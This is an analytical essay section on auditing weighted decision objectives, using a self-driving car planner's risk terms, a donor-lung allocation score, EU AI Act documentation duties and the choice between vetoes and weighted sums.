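The self-driving car planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, which the first section introduced, is a good subject for such an audit because they published its formulas. The planner calculates a road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk cost of a path is

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R.

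| Term | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Overall risk, J_B | Average risk across road users |
| Equality, J_E | Average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Worst-off, J_M | The greatest possible harm to anyone, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
| Responsibility, J_R | Each road user's risk times r, a number from 0 to just below 1 for how responsible they are for the danger, added up |

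The preprint misprints the last term as w_B·J_B, which would cancel the first term and remove overall risk from the formula. The surrounding text shows that the last term should contain J_R.

Another problem is that J_B is an average while J_R is a sum. With n road users, the two terms together multiply a person's risk by w_B·(1/n − r). With five road users, this multiplier is negative when r is above 0.2, so the planner could lower its cost by putting a careless cyclist in more danger. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), divides J_R by n. The multiplier is then w_B·(1 − r)/n, which is always positive.

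Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights as an example setting. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner imposed much less risk on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic follows fixed paths and can't react to the car.

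This comparison shows the benefit of counting other people's risk. It can't show whether the three remaining principles had equal influence, because the ethical planner always used all three together.

The formulas give a reason to doubt that the stated weighting matches the system's priorities. Suppose one road user faces a 0.01 probability of a collision with harm of 0.5. The overall-risk term is 0.005, while the worst-off term, which ignores probability, is 0.5 before the exponent γ is applied. A γ of about 7.6 would shrink the worst-off term to 0.005 as well. But only differences between paths affect the choice, and the table, which uses a γ of 7.6 purely for illustration, shows that making the two terms equal in size doesn't make them vary equally between paths.

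| Improvement from one path to another | Fall in overall-risk term | Fall in worst-off term |
|---|---|---|
| Probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01, with harm at 0.5 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Harm falls from 0.5 to 0.4, with probability at 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Harm falls from 0.9 to 0.8, with probability at 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.27 |

With equal weights, the worst-off term has no influence in the first comparison, four times as much influence as overall risk in the second, and more than 250 times as much in the third.

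### Later evidence on the planner's weights

For the thesis, Geisslinger replaced the equal weights with ones from a survey. It asked nine questions, each offering a choice between two ways of distributing collision probability and harm between two people. The average weights from 247 participants were 53.5 per cent for overall risk, 34.7 per cent for the worst-off and 11.7 per cent for equality. Individual answers varied widely, and most participants were men in their twenties. A weighted sum of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of participants, compared with about 7 per cent if people had answered at random.

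The survey turns weights into choices, as an audit should, but it measures harm differently from the planner. In one example question, the greatest possible harm is 0.6 in one option and 1.0 in the other. The survey's calculations use the plain difference of 0.4, whereas the planner raises harm to a power, so a weight of 34.7 per cent means something different in the planner. The question also uses collision probabilities of 20 to 80 per cent, but the average risk in the simulations was below one in 10,000.

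Geisslinger then ran the planner on the 2,000 scenarios with each principle alone and with the survey weights. The table gives the total harm from simulated accidents.

| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
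| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

In every group, the planner with survey weights produced almost the same harm as the planner that considered only overall risk. Overall risk therefore seems to dominate the blend without the stated weights showing it, although different paths can produce similar totals. The planner that used only the worst-off principle did barely better than one that ignored risk. Its worst-off term may have been too small, relative to the terms for speed and lane position, to affect the planner's choices, or ignoring probability, as this principle does, may be a poor way to avoid accidents. Running the blend without the worst-off term would show how much that term contributes, but the thesis doesn't include this test or a weight sweep.

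Another result in the thesis suggests the opposite. Geisslinger used regression to predict each term from the other two. The coefficient was 1.011 for predicting the worst-off term from overall risk, and 0.0013 for the reverse. Dividing the first by the second shows that the worst-off term's variance is about 780 times that of overall risk. With equal weights, the worst-off term's effective weight would be over 99 per cent. The two results are compatible if most of that variation lies between situations, where it can't affect a choice. The regression may also have used different units for different terms, since its values for overall risk exceed 1, the highest value the definition allows. Calculating the effective weights within each situation from the planner's logs could settle this.

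In the thesis, Geisslinger also compared where the car would be after two seconds if it followed each principle's preferred path. The positions were often close together, but in some scenarios they were more than 10 metres apart. He suggests collecting scenarios in which the principles conflict and using them to test the ethics of self-driving cars. The weights matter most in these scenarios.

An audit of the weights can't detect errors in the risk estimates. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A driver with the car in their blind spot, for example, is much less certain about what it will do than the car is. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party, but this seems wrong, because its harm formula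 includes both vehicles' masses and treats pedestrians and cyclists separately.

In 683 simulated scenarios, Tolksdorf and colleagues compared a planner that considers only the car's perspective with one that considers everyone's. The planner that considers everyone's perspective accepted 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk for the car and reduced the risk for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The researchers did not test the weights of the Munich principles.

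### A deployed example: who gets a donor lung

The United States allocates donor lungs using a published weighted score, and researchers have measured the effects of changes to its details. The score is similar in structure to an AI system's blended moral objective. It adds points based on statistical predictions of survival to fixed points for priorities such as being a child. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the policy, introduced the score in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and those that took effect on 7 May 2026.

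| Attribute | Original weight | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (predicted survival without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Short distance from the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

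The first two attributes have equal weights but affect scores very differently. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) reports the spread of both predictions among adults on the waiting list. Applying OPTN's formulas to these figures gives a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points for survival after a transplant. For urgency, half of the candidates score below about 0.4 points, while the most urgent score over 24. Urgency therefore makes little difference between most pairs of candidates, but it can outweigh almost everything else for the sickest.

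Blood type had a nominal weight of 5 points, but at first no candidate could get more than 0.455, the score for type O candidates. They can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, and they compete for those lungs with candidates of other blood types. The original points match the steep formula that OPTN still uses for height and antibodies, which gives a candidate who is incompatible with half of all donors (100^0.5 − 1)/99, or 9 per cent, of the available points.

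The designers missed the problem because of an error in their simulation, which let type O candidates receive lungs from donors of every blood type. A screening rule prevents this in practice, as OPTN (2023) explains. The simulation had predicted that type O candidates would receive transplants more often, but they received 276 in the first three months, down from 308 in the three months before. The designers discovered the problem quickly because they had a prediction to compare with the results.

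In September 2023, OPTN raised the points for type O to 5 and those for type A from 0.05 to 0.30. This increased type O's advantage over type A more than elevenfold without changing the nominal weight. After adjusting for differences such as urgency and height, Lyden and colleagues estimate that the transplant rate for type O candidates rose by 29 per cent, from 0.40 to 0.52 times type A's rate before the change, which still left a large gap.

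The correction also narrowed the gap in transplant rates between tall and short candidates, although the points for height had not changed. Relatively tall candidates received transplants at 1.65 times the rate of relatively short ones before the correction and 1.42 times after it. Lyden and colleagues estimate that using the new points from the start would have left total waiting-list deaths at about 105, with 4.6 fewer among type O candidates and 4.8 more among types A and B. These estimates compare two periods, so other changes over time could have contributed, but the change in transplant rates by blood type was similar when they used only the first four months of each period.

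The 2026 change shows how a new scoring formula can matter more than a new weight. OPTN wanted fewer lungs to be offered out of order, a problem it linked partly to the complexity of long-distance offers. It raised the weight for a short distance from 10 to 15, reduced the other weights in proportion, and replaced the formula that converts distance into points.

| Distance from donor hospital (nautical miles) | Points before | Points after |
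|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

The weight rose by half, but the advantage of being 400 miles away instead of 1,000 rose sevenfold, from 1.3 to 9.0 points. The new advantage is almost twice the full allowance for blood type O. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, OPTN's own lung committee unanimously opposed the change because it feared more urgent patients would die. OPTN plans to compare deaths and transplants before and after the change by blood type, height, urgency and other characteristics. A change to a formula calls for this kind of repeat audit, even when the weights stay the same.

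### What European law requires developers to document

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation. The Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use, so a moral objective alone does not bring a system under this duty. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain. Developers must state the system's optimisation goal and explain "the relevance of the different parameters". They must also record their main design choices, testing procedures and metrics, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. Responsible staff must date and sign the test reports.

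These duties do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

Annex IV does not define "relevance" or specify how to measure it, so a developer might try to satisfy this requirement by listing the nominal weights. For the original lung score, the developer would have reported 5 points for blood type when no patient could receive more than 0.455. Effective weights, switching points and ablation results would be much more informative, and the developer could include them in the test reports that the annex already requires.

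Geisslinger proposes a similar duty for makers of self-driving cars, who would have to disclose how their software meets ethical requirements. He notes that full disclosure could reveal trade secrets, and that publishing the code helps only if people can interpret it. Testing the car's behaviour in chosen scenarios avoids both problems, but regulators would first have to agree on what behaviour is acceptable.

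### Would strict rules be easier to audit?

A designer could avoid much of this work by replacing the rule penalty with a veto, which removes forbidden options before the system compares the rest. The auditor would then only have to search the log for cases where the system chose a forbidden option when a permitted one was available, and a single case would prove a fault. The designer wouldn't have to justify an exchange rate or worry about the spread of the scores. A strict ranking of principles, in which each one matters only if the higher ones are tied, has similar advantages.

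This is a good argument for vetoing acts that a program can reliably recognise, provided a permitted alternative always exists. A chatbot can always refuse to answer, so a veto on lies about doses would be easier to audit than a large penalty. The program could still miss a lie under either method.

The argument is weaker when risk is a matter of degree. Every path a car can take involves some risk, and Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a car that accepted none would never move. Their planner therefore has a maximum acceptable risk, which someone has to choose, just as someone has to choose the weights. When no path meets the limit, the planner chooses by the weighted risk cost alone. The auditor still has to check the weights, because they determine which path the car takes in the most dangerous situations.

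A stricter limit is not always safer. Total harm in the simulations fell from 15.21 to 12.00 as Geisslinger tightened the limit from none to one in 100,000, but it rose to 12.73 at one in a million. He attributes the rise to the simulation, in which other drivers don't react when the car slows down or stops. Still, designers who only checked a log for compliance with the limit would have missed the extra harm.

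The lung policy had the same weakness. Before 2023, it offered lungs to one category of candidates after another, so a patient just inside a distance boundary could get an offer before a much sicker patient just outside it. Anyone could have checked that hospitals followed this order, but the check would not have shown whether the order was good. The screening rule for blood type is also a veto, and it contributed to the low transplant rate for type O candidates even though it worked as intended.

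For many systems, the best design is probably a veto on a few grave acts and a weighted sum for everything else. The auditor can then check whether the system ever breaches the veto and what trade-offs the weights produce. The log should also record which option would have won without the veto, to show how often the veto changes the choice. It may be unnecessary if it never does, and if it changes most choices, the weights have little effect on the system's decisions.
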